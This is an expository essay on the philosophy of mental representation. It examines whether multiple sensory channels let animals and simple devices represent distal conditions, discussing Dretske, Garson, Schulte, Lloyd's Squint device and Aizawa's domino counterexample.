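# Redundant Channels as a Test of Representation in Animals and Machines

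## Correlation, representation and the problem of distance

In the philosophy of mind, a representation is an internal state that is about something and can be right or wrong about it, such as the belief that spring is coming. Its content is what it is about. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, describes content as a line between the possibilities that would make the representation true and those that would not. Since the 1970s, some philosophers have tried to explain how something purely physical, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, could have content without anyone to interpret it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes explaining why a state has any content at all from explaining why it has its particular content.

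A recurring proposal in this literature links redundancy to representation. An animal that can detect a snake by sight, sound and smell seems to have an internal state that is about the snake. An animal with one fixed reaction to one stimulus may have only a state that tends to correlate with snakes. Starting with a device that has no redundancy helps show what redundancy might add.

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two bonded metals. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends until it opens an electrical contact and the furnace stops. The open contact correlates with the room being warm, meaning that a warm room is more probable when the contact is open. It also correlates with the strip being warm and with the strip being bent, and normally all three conditions occur together.

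Suppose someone holds a candle under the strip in a freezing room, and the contact opens. This is an error if the open contact represents the temperature of the room, but not if it represents the temperature of the strip, which is warm. If someone instead bends the cold strip with pliers so that the contact opens, this is also an error if the contact represents the strip's temperature, and is correct only if it represents the strip's curvature. The correlations don't determine which of these the contact represents, or whether it represents anything.

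Engineers built thermostats to keep rooms warm, and perhaps that purpose settles what a thermostat represents. But nobody built the toad, so what it represents needs another explanation. Explaining content by somebody's purposes also leaves the content of those purposes unexplained.

### Meaning that cannot be false

The usual starting point is the distinction between natural and non-natural meaning in Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Spots on a patient's skin that mean measles have natural meaning, because they cannot mean measles if the patient does not have it. Three rings on the bell of a bus have non-natural meaning. They mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake and there are empty seats.

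Like the rings, thoughts can be false, but Grice's account of the rings doesn't help explain thoughts. He holds that a person means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Intentions already have content, so the account assumes what a theory of mental content has to explain. A naturalist has to start from natural signs like the spots and explain how something can represent falsely, as the rings can, without relying on anyone's intentions.

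Fred Dretske gave natural meaning an exact form. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) says that a signal carries the information that a source is in condition F when the probability of F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but would be less than 1 without the signal. By this definition, false information is not a kind of information.

Dretske required a probability of 1 partly to preserve what he called the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a threshold of 0.9, the principle fails because two links of 0.91 each can leave a probability of about 0.83 from end to end. But the principle also means that a state at the end of a chain carries information about every link. If the thermostat's contact carries information about the room, it does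 so by carrying information about the strip.

Dretske's definition excludes some candidates for what a signal carries information about. The thermometer in his room carries information about that room but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because the reading depends only on the temperature of his room. However, the definition doesn't exclude anything in the causal chain between the room and the reading.

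A looser notion of correlation does not allow for error either. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, treat correlation as a statistical relation between types of event, such as smoke and fire, or the number of rings in a trunk and the age of the tree. Smoke without fire weakens the correlation but is not itself an error, though a walker who sees it and calls the fire brigade has made one.

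This is why so many philosophers take the mark of representation proper to be the possibility of misrepresentation, in which a representation occurs when what it represents is not the case. A state counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a day without sun. The requirement should not be applied to every content. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober allow that a few contents might never be false, and object only to theories that make all misrepresentation impossible.

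### Two ways of getting the content wrong

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it, which leaves no room for error. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in bad light and takes it for a cat. Because a small fox caused her state, the state's content becomes "a cat or a small fox", and Joan was right. Any other mistake would widen the content in the same way. The disjunction problem is to explain why a state represents one condition rather than the full list of conditions that can cause it, joined by "or".

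The distality problem is to explain why a state represents something out in the world (the distal condition) rather than what happens at the sensor or sense organ (the proximal condition). When someone sees a chair across the room, the chair and the pattern on the retina are both part of the causal history of what goes on in the brain. Yet the person sees a chair, something solid and some way off. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, they would not try to walk over and sit on it.

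The distality and disjunction problems are easy to confuse because in both cases a theory assigns a belief an unwanted content. Roche and Sober separate them with a diagram. In it, a causal chain runs over time from some earlier event to the presence of a dog, then to a retinal state, and then to a belief. The distality problem is about where along this chain the belief's content lies. A theory can also go too far back and make the belief about whatever brought the dog there. The disjunction problem concerns the move from "dog" to "dog or distant fox", which is a logical step rather than a causal one, because an animal that is a dog is at that same moment a dog or a distant fox.

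The problems posed by foxes and retinal patterns also need different solutions. One old proposal counts only what causes the state under normal conditions, with good light, a short distance and nothing in the way. This may well exclude foxes, because nobody confuses them with dogs in good light. It does not exclude retinal patterns because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, dogs seen under the best conditions still produce their effect by way of the retina. Conversely, stipulating that perceptual states concern things outside the body would exclude retinal patterns but not foxes.

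### What functions add

The most popular way of making room for error appeals to functions. A part's function is what it is for, and a part can have a function that it fails to perform: a damaged pineal gland is still for secreting melatonin. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which functions settle, at least in part, what a state represents. Its defenders mostly want functions that no mind has assigned, and they find them in history. On Karen Neander's definition, the function of an organ is to do whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors to survive and reproduce, and that led natural selection to favour them. Other authors let learning play the part of natural selection. (There are rival accounts on which a function is simply a part's present contribution to the workings of the whole, but their critics doubt that these leave enough room for malfunction.)

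Put this together with correlation and the result looks promising. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and misrepresentation is what happens when it occurs without performing that function. Not everyone accepts that a job plus a correlation amounts to a content. Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla are among the doubters whom Mann and Pain answer. Even granting that it does, the distality problem survives, and the toad shows why. A cluster of cells in the toad's midbrain responds to worms. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, uses these cells to state the difficulty, which one can lay out in steps:

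1. Selection favoured the toad's visual mechanism because it activated these cells in response to worms.
2. The mechanism could respond to worms only by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina.
3. So selection also favoured it for responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina.
4. So the mechanism has both functions, and a theory that reads content off function has no ground yet for choosing the worm.

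The third step seems sound, because a toad that had stopped responding to the retinal pattern would have stopped catching worms.

Garson distinguishes the distality problem from a dispute over whether the toad represents the worm as a worm, as food, or as a small, long thing moving lengthwise. All sides of that dispute agree that the toad's state is about an object in front of it, and the distality problem is to explain what justifies this.

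### The magnetic bacterium

Dretske's own example, from 1986, uses a simpler organism than the toad. Certain aquatic bacteria contain magnetosomes, small structures that hold crystals of magnetite and together work like a compass needle. The earth's magnetic field aligns the cell but does not pull it along; the cell moves by swimming. Because the field lines slope, swimming along them takes the bacterium down towards the oxygen-poor mud and away from oxygen-rich water, which is deadly to it.

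A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacterium upwards to its death. Dretske was looking for a mistake that did not depend on any human interpreter, and this looks like one. Whether it is one depends on what the magnetosomes have the function of indicating. Moving a northern bacterium south of the equator helps to distinguish the possible functions, because the field lines there slope the other way and the bacterium would swim up even without a bar magnet.

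| If the magnetosomes indicate ... | Bar magnet leads the cell up | Northern cell moved south |
|---|---|---|
| the way to oxygen-poor water | error | error |
| the direction of the earth's magnetic north | error | no error |
| the direction of the field at the cell | no error | no error |

Selection gives some support to every row. The ancestors that survived were those that reached the mud, which they did by lining up with the field around them and so heading north. Dretske concluded that a creature this simple offers no unambiguous case of misrepresentation.

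The bacteria example fits the distality problem a little loosely. Worms cause patterns on a toad's retina, but oxygen-poor water does not cause the magnetosomes to point anywhere; it lies in the direction in which they point. Denying that bacteria represent anything would still leave the problem unsolved for the person looking at the chair.

Some teleosemanticists think they can do better with the same materials. Neander noticed that selection favoured the toad's response to retinal patterns because it was a means of responding to worms, but not the reverse. So the worm is the content. This seems right about toads. It helps less with the bacterium, because Neander also holds that selection cannot favour a sensitivity that a system never had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with frogs, whose eyes are not sensitive to nutritional value. Magnetosomes are not sensitive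 to oxygen, so the same principle rules out the top row of the table before the asymmetry can be applied.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at what the system that uses the state needs to do its job. A frog is nourished by food, not by light or retinal images, so its state is about food. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain that, by this reasoning, the magnetosomes' content is roughly that oxygen lies the other way, and the bar magnet does produce an error. So two leading theories of this family seem to put the content in different rows, even for the same bacterium with the same history. On Millikan's theory, a state with a single cause at the sensor can still be about something distant, so anyone who thinks redundancy is necessary has to answer her argument.

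### One channel or several

The thermostat's goal does not settle the matter. A goal-directed system tends to reach or keep a certain condition despite disturbances, and a thermostat wired to a furnace is a modest example because the furnace runs longer when a window is open. But the thermostat keeps its strip warm at least as reliably as it keeps the room warm, and when a candle heats the strip, the furnace stays off even as the room cools.

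The thermostat and the bacterium each have a single channel, one causal route by which a condition in the world can affect the internal state. In every case cited as evidence that the state represents the distal condition, some proximal condition was also present.

Mann and Pain report an argument by John Haugeland, who imagined insect-eating birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. Every normal bird's detector also responds to a certain pattern of red and green stripes. Haugeland denied that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because nothing apart from the detector's normal operation makes yellow its target. On his view, people can make that mistake partly because they have other tests for yellow, such as a second look, a colorimeter or a chemical analysis.

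Nicholas Shea's recent theory of representation includes a similar idea. Shea requires a state to help produce robust behaviour, which means in part that the behaviour must occur in response to a range of different inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement, while one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it. For Shea, the requirement helps determine whether a system represents anything at all, and other parts of the theory determine whether the contents are distal or proximal.

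The bolder proposal is that several channels can settle that choice too. Suppose the bacterium also had a light sensor, so that either dim light or the pull of the magnetic field could trigger the same internal state. Neither the field nor dim light would then accompany the state every time, but oxygen-poor water would, when all went well. Dretske and Dan Lloyd, among others, have held in different ways that a state comes to represent a distal condition, and not merely to correlate with it, when more than one channel leads from that condition to the state, which is not so in the simple cases.

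## Dretske's argument from two routes to one condition

Dretske proposed the second channel in *Misrepresentation* (1986), where he also gave up on the magnetic bacterium as a clear case of error. The simplest organism he was prepared to credit with a clear error can detect one distal condition in several ways and learn new ways of detecting it. His argument depends heavily on this ability to learn.

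The paper relies on a notion that Dretske calls functional meaning. Slater (1990) quotes the paper's definition in *Naturalizing Semantics*, and a fuel gauge illustrates it. A needle on FULL means that the tank is full if the needle's function is to indicate how much fuel there is, and if it does this partly by indicating, when on FULL, that the tank is full. A needle stuck on FULL indicates nothing about the tank, but it keeps its functional meaning, so it can misrepresent an empty tank as full.

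In Dretske's earlier work, a signal carried information about something only if it gave that thing a probability of 1, backed by a law. Indicating is a looser relation. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door partly because squirrels and woodpeckers don't ring doorbells. No law of nature stops them, and if they started ringing doorbells, the bell would no longer indicate a visitor.

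People gave the needle its function, but Dretske needs functions that arise without people and single out the distal condition. His remarks on the fruit fly explain why he thought natural selection alone was not enough. The fly has a photoreceptor that leads it to dark places, which also tend to be humid. Dretske accepts that the photoreceptor has the function of getting the fly to humid places, but he explains how it does so in terms of light alone, and nothing in the fly has to indicate humidity. Slater thinks a teleological theory has more to offer here, because a magnetic sense like the bacterium's would probably not have evolved where following the field did not lead to safe water. Dretske was not persuaded by this kind of reply. With one channel, a description of what happens at the sensor seemed to him enough to explain how the mechanism works, so he added a second channel to make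 that description insufficient.

### Ruling out each stimulus

Garson and Slater both quote the central passages of the argument. It can be laid out like this, with F for the distal condition, S1 and S2 for two proximal conditions, and R for the internal state:

1. The organism has a detection system with the function of enabling it to detect F.
2. F produces at least two different proximal conditions, S1 and S2.
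3. Either of them is enough, by itself, to produce R, which then guides what the organism does.
4. R does not indicate S1, because R also occurs when only S2 is present. For the same reason, R does not indicate S2.
5. R does indicate F, because S1 and S2 both normally come from F.
6. R can have the function of indicating only something that it normally does indicate.
7. So, of F, S1 and S2, only F can be R's functional meaning. If R occurs without F, it misrepresents.

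The two routes may use different senses, such as sight and hearing, or one sense that picks up different signs of F, as when an animal recognises a snake by either its outline or its movement. Dretske allows both, since he needs only a mechanism that turns various inputs into "one output-determining state".

Dretske's 1981 book had appealed instead to perceptual constancy, in which perception follows a stable feature of an object, such as its size, while the stimulation varies. His summary of the book describes sensory inputs that share no physical property but lead to the same cognitive outcome because they carry the same information.

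Garson's example for the 1986 argument is a kangaroo rat, a small desert rodent, that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound. Some invented numbers make step 4 easier to check. Suppose R has occurred a hundred times in the rat's life. A snake-shaped pattern on the retina produced it 55 times, with no rattle, and a rattle produced it the other 45 times, with no pattern. A snake was present on 95 of the hundred occasions. Given R, the probability of the pattern is 0.55, of the sound 0.45, and of a snake 0.95, so R indicates the snake best of the three.

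The result holds only if the rat meets some snakes that it can see but not hear, or hear but not see. If every snake in the rat's surroundings rattled in full view, R would occur with both the pattern and the sound every time, and step 4 would be false even though the rat had two working channels.

### The list, and the answer from learning

Dretske himself raises a fourth candidate. R might mean "a snake-shaped pattern or a rattling sound". With the invented numbers, the probability of this given R is 1, higher than the snake's 0.95.

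If that is the content, the rat makes almost no mistakes. If a dry seed pod rattles in the wind and the rat jumps away, it has not made a mistake, because there was a rattling sound. R would be wrong only if it occurred with neither stimulus, for instance because some neurons fired on their own. So the second channel rules out each stimulus alone as the content, but leaves "one or the other", which still concerns the rat's own eyes and ears. In trying to solve the distality problem, the argument runs into the disjunction problem.

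Dretske answers that some animals have an association mechanism, a learning process that lets new stimuli trigger an existing internal state. In classical conditioning, for example, if a bright light produces R and a tone regularly comes with the light, the tone eventually produces R without the light. Dretske thinks almost any stimulus can become a trigger this way, provided it has been a sign of F in the animal's experience.

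If the kangaroo rat can learn, its list of triggers can change. Suppose it has often noticed a certain smell when it saw or heard snakes, and eventually the smell alone produces R. The list has then grown from two members to three. Another rat from the same litter might instead learn to react to a trembling of the ground. Each rat has a finite list of triggers at any given moment, but no list holds for its whole life. The connection to snakes stays constant, because a new stimulus becomes a trigger only by having accompanied snakes. Dretske concludes that R has no "time-invariant" meaning at the level of stimuli, so there is nothing at that level that R could have the function of indicating over time.

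Suppose the rat then sniffs a rock where a snake lay an hour ago. R occurs, and the rat jumps away from a bare rock. The smell is on R's current list of triggers, so on the list reading there is no error. On Dretske's reading, R means that a snake is present, so this is an error.

### Does learning get rid of the list?

Slater finds the phrase "time-invariant" ambiguous. It might mean that the list of triggers could not have changed, or only that it did not change. A kangaroo rat might have a working association mechanism but never encounter a new sign of snakes, so that its list could have changed but never did. It is unclear why the mere possibility of change should stop R from having the function of indicating a pattern or a sound. Dretske can't easily say that it does, because he lets the doorbell's meaning depend on how squirrels actually behave, not on how they might.

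If the argument instead requires the list to actually change, it works at most for animals that have learned something, and Slater doubts that it works even for all of them. If the list changes slowly, one could say that R had one functional meaning for a long time and then another. The rat's R would mean "pattern or sound" in its first year and "pattern, sound or smell" in its second. Dretske wants R to have a single meaning for the animal's whole life, but an opponent can ask why it has to.

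Slater also attacks the claim that the snake stays constant. This is guaranteed only if every stimulus the animal learns really is a sign of F, which would make the animal what Slater calls a Perfect Learner. But real animals become averse to harmless foods that merely tasted unfamiliar, and they go on avoiding things long after the danger has gone. A rat that had a bad encounter with a snake beside a strong-smelling bush might learn the smell of the bush. If it learned enough stimuli like this, R would stop being a reliable sign of snakes, and by step 6 it could no longer have the function of indicating them. It would be circular to reply that the bush did go with snakes in the rat's experience, meaning the world as the rat takes it to be, because that reply uses the notion of representation that the theory is supposed to explain.

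The objection seems weaker than the point about the dull life. Dretske doesn't need learning to be perfect, as long as most of the cues real rats learn do accompany snakes. R would then still normally indicate snakes, and the bush would be an ordinary source of error. But he does need a reason to treat the bush as a failure of the learning process, when that process may have run exactly as it did for the smell of the snake. The evolutionary history of the rat's association mechanism might supply one, though the rat's own history of learning doesn't obviously do so.

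*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) also brings evolution into its objections to Dretske. It starts from a complaint by Jerry Fodor, who, like Dretske, wanted to explain content in terms of causes. Dretske seems to need a sharp line between a period of learning, in which a state acquires its meaning, and a later period in which the meaning is fixed and the state can be wrong. Fodor asks what would mark the end of the learning period.

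This seems to fit Dretske's earlier theory better than it fits the argument from two routes. The association mechanism never has to stop, since R is supposed to mean "snake" throughout. But a smaller version of the problem returns with each new stimulus. If a rustle of leaves sets off R after the rat has heard leaves and snakes together twice, it is unclear whether the rat has learned the rustle as a sign of snakes or R has misfired. On Dretske's account R means "snake" either way, so this matters little for the content of R, though it makes it harder to say exactly which signs are on the rat's list at a given time.

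Dennett would accept some indeterminacy, because he rejects the demand for a uniquely correct content. He describes the coin tester in an American drinks machine, which accepts quarters. Someone ships the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which it can't tell from quarters. Its insides haven't changed, but whether its accepting state means "quarter" or "quarter-balboa" depends on what its owners have selected it for. Dennett holds that when two readings of a device's function are equally well supported, no further fact decides between them, and he says the same of animals. If he is right, a list that fits the rat's history as well as the snake does would not need refuting, because R's content would be indeterminate between the two.

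### Garson's repair and Schulte's reply

Dretske talks as though R had two kinds of meaning, a lasting one about the snake and a passing one about whatever is on the list at the time, which raises the question of why only the lasting one should count. Garson thinks Dretske should not have granted the passing one. In teleosemantics, function determines content. The kangaroo rat's species has a mechanism whose function is to produce R in response to whatever stimuli the association mechanism happens to recruit, and no mechanism whose function is to produce R in response to a particular finite list. So R does not mean the list, even for a single rat at a single moment.

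This deals neatly with the rat that leads a dull life. Its triggers never changed, but it inherited the same mechanism as relatives with more varied lives, and the mechanism has the same function in all of them. This also gives some ground for calling the smelly bush case a failure, if selection favoured the association mechanism for picking up signs of snakes. Garson adds that Dretske is pointing out that some animals do learn in this way and so don't face the problem, rather than making up a principle just to get rid of the list. Garson lists Dennett, Neander and Loewer, in *From Information to Intentionality*, as critics of the details of Dretske's solution, but he judges the solution fairly robust and would build it into Neander's version of teleosemantics.

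The repair still has a gap. It excludes finite lists, but "whatever stimuli the association mechanism recruits" is itself a description of what happens at the senses, and it holds for the whole of every rat's life. So R might mean that a stimulus of that sort is present, and R would then again be correct at the bare rock, because the smell there is a recruited stimulus. Garson could answer that the recruited stimuli have nothing in common except their connection with snakes. But each of them either produced R from birth or has often occurred together with something that already did, and that description, though clumsy, doesn't mention snakes. One can reply that rats with this mechanism survived because it got them away from snakes, not because it responded to recruited stimuli as such. That may well be right, but it is an argument from what selection favoured, and somebody could try the same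 argument on an animal with one channel.

In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies to Garson and defends his own view, which gives constancy mechanisms the central role. He argues that Garson's proposal faces two problems that defeat it, which he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions.

Garson's defence rests on a factual claim about which animals have association mechanisms and which of their states those mechanisms feed. A kangaroo rat plausibly learns the smell of a snake, but it is less clear that the learned smell produces the same state as the sight of one. It might produce a separate state that leads to the same jump, and then there would be no single R for the argument to be about. The toad's worm-detecting cells raise a similar worry. They belong to the visual system, and Garson wants to say that their activity is about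 worms. To use Dretske's solution for them, he would need evidence that new kinds of stimuli keep getting connected to those cells, not just that toads can learn.

Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that a response function is a function to respond to something by doing something, such as producing R in response to snakes. Dretske holds that learning, as well as natural selection, can confer functions, so an animal's response functions are likely to change within its lifetime. Once the smell triggers R, and the connection persists because it has been useful, the rat seems to have acquired the function of producing R in response to that smell. At any moment it would then have a finite set of such functions, one for each stimulus it has learned or inherited, and the set would grow as it learned. That would bring back the temporary list that Garson denied.

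Garson could insist that only functions shared by the whole species determine content. The learned connections would then confer no functions of their own, and the kangaroo rat's learning would matter only because of the inherited mechanism behind it. This position is coherent but quite different from Dretske's, in which meaning comes from what an individual animal learns.

### Several fixed routes and no learning

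Suppose a kangaroo rat is born with both connections, from sight and from sound, and can never add a third. Steps 1 to 5 of the argument still hold. R still indicates snakes, and it still indicates neither the pattern alone nor the sound alone. But "a pattern or a sound" is now a candidate for R's content for the rat's whole life, and if the rat's ancestors had the same two connections, it was also a candidate while selection shaped the mechanism. Garson's repair doesn't help, because this species has a mechanism that responds to a fixed, finite list. Dretske's own reasoning therefore leaves R's content undetermined between the snake and the list, much as it left the bacterium's undetermined with one channel. Ten fixed channels wouldn't settle the content either, since they would only make the list longer.

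Dretske seems to have been willing to accept something like this. In a letter that Dennett quotes, he says he doesn't think there are or can be innate concepts or beliefs, because beliefs serve to explain learned behaviour. Dennett's counterexample is a newly hatched cuckoo, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dennett thinks this behaviour has a meaning for the bird, whether or not the bird has any inkling of it. The two rats show the difficulty with Dretske's position more plainly. Both jump away when a seed pod rattles, and they may be using the same connection from ear to brain, yet only the rat that can learn smells has clearly made a mistake about a snake.

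Dennett also suggests extending the argument to innate states. If trial and error within one life can give a state its meaning, then natural selection, which is trial and error over many generations, should be able to do the same. This can be applied to the rat with fixed connections, which Dennett doesn't discuss. Perhaps its distant ancestors produced R only at the sight of a snake, later ones added the sound, and others lost one trigger and gained another, while R went on getting rats away from snakes. Then the snake would cover the lineage's whole history, but no single list of triggers would. This only works if the triggers changed. If a lineage had the same two from the beginning, a list of those two would still cover its whole history.

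Balthazar's case about constancy shows how much can depend on that history. A lineage has a visual system that could track a distal condition through many kinds of stimulation, but while selection is shaping the system, the surroundings are so uniform that only one kind ever occurs. The distal condition and that one stimulus then always occur together, and the unused ability gives no reason to favour the distal condition as what the system represents. The same reasoning seems to apply to separate channels. If all the snakes that mattered to selection were silent, a rat's ability to hear rattling would not count towards what R means, however well it worked.

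Anyone who thinks an animal with fixed channels can represent a snake, whatever the history of its triggers, needs a different reason for rejecting the list. In *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, Aizawa (1994) says that Dretske's paper is perhaps the closest to Dan Lloyd's theory. Lloyd keeps the several channels but rejects the appeal to learning.

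## Lloyd's three conditions: several channels, convergence and use

Dan Lloyd's theory allows an internal state to represent only a single natural event, which rules out a list such as "a snake-shaped pattern or a rattling sound". In *Mental representation from the bottom up*, Lloyd (1987) proposes that a device represents something when it changes state on receiving information over several channels from a single source. The changed state is the representation, and its content is the source that would give rise to that information. This allows for error, because the information can sometimes arrive without such a source.

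Two years later, in the book *Simple Minds*, Lloyd restated the theory in terms of probability. Dretske's early theory had required a probability of 1, but Aizawa explains that Lloyd requires only that an internal event r changes the probability of an outside event o. If it does, o also changes the probability of r. Representation, however, runs in only one direction. The name "Fred" represents Fred, but Fred does not represent his name. Lloyd therefore adds the rule that r depends on o if o is more probable given r than r is given o.

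### The conditions

Lloyd's definition, which Anderson, in *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, also quotes, makes a natural event r a representation if it meets three conditions:

1. **Multiple channels.** There are at least two events, v1, v2 and so on, and r depends on at least two of them occurring together.
2. **Convergence.** There are single events, u1, u2 and so on, and all the v's depend on each of these u's. What r represents is the u with the highest probability given r. If there is a tie, r is ambiguous.
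3. **Uptake.** r has the capacity to cause another representation or some salient behaviour.

In the simplest cases, the v's are the responses of separate sensors, and the u's are things in the world that can set off all the sensors at once. The v's can also be events deep inside a brain. Lloyd calls his theory "dialectical" because signals can converge on one representing device, spread out again and converge on the next.

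Taken literally, the multiple channel condition excludes almost nothing. Suppose r depends on one sensor alone. Then r still changes the probability of a conjunction of two events, such as this sensor firing and a coin landing heads in another town. Aizawa therefore reads the condition more strictly, as requiring that r occur only when the events occur together, and some of Lloyd's remarks support this reading. An and-gate works this way, since it produces an output only when all its inputs are active. Lloyd also allows a majority-rule device, which might need any two inputs out of three.

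For Lloyd, a natural event is a whole made up of parts. Fertilization, gestation and birth are parts of reproduction, whereas giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank account are not parts of any larger whole. He thinks the difference shows in language, where we refer to an artificial event with a plural noun, a phrase such as "the earthquake and attendant tidal wave", or a term coined for the purpose.

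The theory needs this restriction. Given any r, "a cow or a horse" is at least as probable as "a cow", so without the restriction the rule of highest probability would favour longer and longer lists. Aizawa wonders whether the restriction goes too far and also rules out representing cars, or an individual such as Benjamin Franklin, because neither is a natural kind.

Lloyd mostly treats the three conditions as sufficient for representation, not as necessary. He accepts that a photograph represents without meeting them, and that they can't explain thoughts about abstract objects or the meaning of "not". He includes the uptake condition because an r with no effects could not help explain what an animal does, not because he thinks representing something consists in having effects.

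### Squint

Lloyd illustrates the theory with an imaginary device called Squint, which lives on a smooth plane and has to move towards light to survive. Its two light sensors have fields of view that cross some way ahead. Each sensor sends a signal to an and-gate. When both signals arrive together, the gate produces r, and r starts a motor that drives Squint forward.

A single lamp in the area where the two sensors' fields overlap sets off both sensors. Two lamps outside the overlap, one in each field, can do the same. Lloyd gives two reasons for saying that r represents the single lamp. A pair of lamps is two events, so it is not a candidate, and it is also less probable. If any given area contains a lamp 1% of the time, and lamps come and go independently, two given areas both contain a lamp only 0.01% of the time. Lloyd presents the lower probability of pairs as a generalisation about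 the world that happens to be true. It would be false on a plane where lamps came in pairs, spaced so that one fell in each field.

This gives Squint a way to be wrong. When two separate lamps set off the sensors, r occurs and Squint drives towards a spot with no light. On Lloyd's theory, r then falsely represents a lamp in the overlap, as it does on the rare occasions when both sensors misfire in the dark. Squint can also miss a lamp because of fog, but a device with one sensor can make that mistake too.

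A lamp gives off heat and has mass, but r represents neither. Lloyd explains that this is because the sensors respond only to light. One sensor would be enough to exclude heat and mass, so the second is justified only if it helps determine where the represented event is and when r is false.

### Requiring both channels, or either

Dretske's kangaroo rat jumps if it either sees or hears the snake. If it were wired like Squint, it would jump only when it both saw and heard the snake.

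Suppose each of two sensors detects 90% of lights and gives a false alarm on 10% of the occasions when there is no light, and that their errors are independent. An and-gate responds only when both sensors do, so it detects 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of lights and gives a false alarm on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the occasions when there is no light. An or-gate needs only one signal, so it misses a light only if both sensors miss it, but it gives a false alarm if either sensor does.

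| Wiring | Lights detected | False alarms in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 10% |
| Two sensors, both required ("and") | 81% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either enough ("or") | 99% | 19% |
| Three sensors, any two enough | 97.2% | 2.8% |

Suppose there is a light on 100 occasions out of 1,000. The and-gate produces r on 81 of these and on 9 of the 900 dark occasions, so r is right 90% of the times it occurs. The or-gate produces r on 99 of the 100 and on 171 of the 900, so r is right about 37% of the times it occurs. A single sensor is right half the times it fires.

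Which wiring serves an animal better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A rat that missed 19% of the snakes around it would probably not live long, while a needless jump does it little harm, so the or-gate seems better for snakes. In Lloyd's story, Squint's ancestors instead had to avoid driving forward in the dark. Anderson takes Lloyd to be recommending two detectors to avoid both missing events and reporting too many. An and-gate with two inputs doesn't achieve this, because it reduces false alarms but increases misses. The majority-rule device produces fewer of both errors than one sensor.

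The two wirings also differ in how they respond to damage. If one of Squint's sensors fails, the and-gate never produces r again, even though the other sensor still works. The rat with Dretske's wiring can still react to the sight of a snake after going deaf. Squint's two channels provide a check on each other but no backup, and Squint would need a third sensor and a majority rule to have both.

These numbers create a problem for Lloyd's rule of direction, which Aizawa reports without objection. Under this rule, r depends on o if Pr(o given r) is greater than Pr(r given o). The ratio of those two probabilities equals Pr(o) divided by Pr(r), so r passes only if o is more common than r. The and-gate produces r 90 times for every 100 lights and passes. But each sensor alone fires 180 times for every 100 lights, so its firing does not depend on the light, and Squint fails the convergence condition.

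Lloyd presumably imagined sensors that misfire less often, but real alarms may well misfire this often. Anderson repeats Ruth Millikan's example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails to signal danger, though more often than not there is none. It would be odd if a slap could not be about danger just because slaps are more common than danger.

Lloyd's wiring also means that he can't use Dretske's main argument against proximal contents. Dretske could say that R indicates neither stimulus, because each is often absent when R occurs. Squint's r occurs only when both sensors fire, so it is a perfect sign of the firing of each. Lloyd has to exclude the sensors through the convergence condition instead. The right sensor's firing does not depend on the left sensor's firing, so the left sensor's firing is not among the u's. This works for anything that happens in only one channel, but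 it doesn't obviously work for something between the lamp and the sensors that affects both.

### Dominoes and surgery

Aizawa describes a device that meets all three conditions and seems to represent nothing. When domino O falls, it knocks over dominoes T1 and T2, which fall only when O does. Domino R falls only when both T1 and T2 fall, and it then knocks over another row. The last domino in that row starts a motor, which moves the box containing the whole arrangement. The device therefore has two channels, a common cause for them and a resulting movement. (If the dominoes never failed, falls of O and R would be equally common and the rule of direction would give no answer, but with an occasional failure at each step it would give one.) Aizawa thinks R's fall is a natural sign of O's fall, just as any domino's fall is a sign of the fall before it, and has no content that could be false.

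Lloyd, who has some sympathy for simple representations, could reply that the dominoes do represent, in a very simple way. In *Consciousness and Its Discontents*, he says that if only one courier ever visits a remote cabin, then on a correlational theory the cabin's doorbell represents her, though a doorbell experiences nothing.

But this reply is harder to accept if a draught blows over T1 and T2 while O is still standing. R then falls, and Lloyd would have to call this a false representation of O's fall, but it's hard to see what the mistake is. When Squint drives towards an empty spot, it fails to get the light it needs, whereas nothing goes badly for the dominoes. The uptake condition doesn't distinguish the two cases because it requires only some effect, which is why Anderson calls it near-empty.

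de Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, draws the line that Lloyd seems to need. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without representing it. Cells in the visual system that pick out edges also conform to physical laws, but they exist because of what they do for the animal, and de Sousa makes this the mark of representation. The dominoes are on the stone's side of the line. Aizawa's counterexample therefore seems to defeat the three conditions as they stand, but not a version that adds a requirement of function.

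Aizawa also objects to Lloyd's evolutionary reason for wanting several channels. Squint's ancestors had a single sensor that sometimes fired in the dark. Some of them evolved a second sensor and an and-gate, made fewer false starts and left more descendants. Lloyd concedes that a better single sensor would have worked just as well.

Aizawa imagines that an accident reduces Squint to one sensor. A surgeon can either split the remaining channel into two poor ones or turn it into one very good one. If each poor channel detected 60% of lights and gave 40% false alarms, the two joined by an and-gate would detect 36% and give 16% false alarms, which is worse on both counts than the original 90% and 10%. Yet only the split restores Squint's status as a representing device, because it gives Squint multiple channels again.

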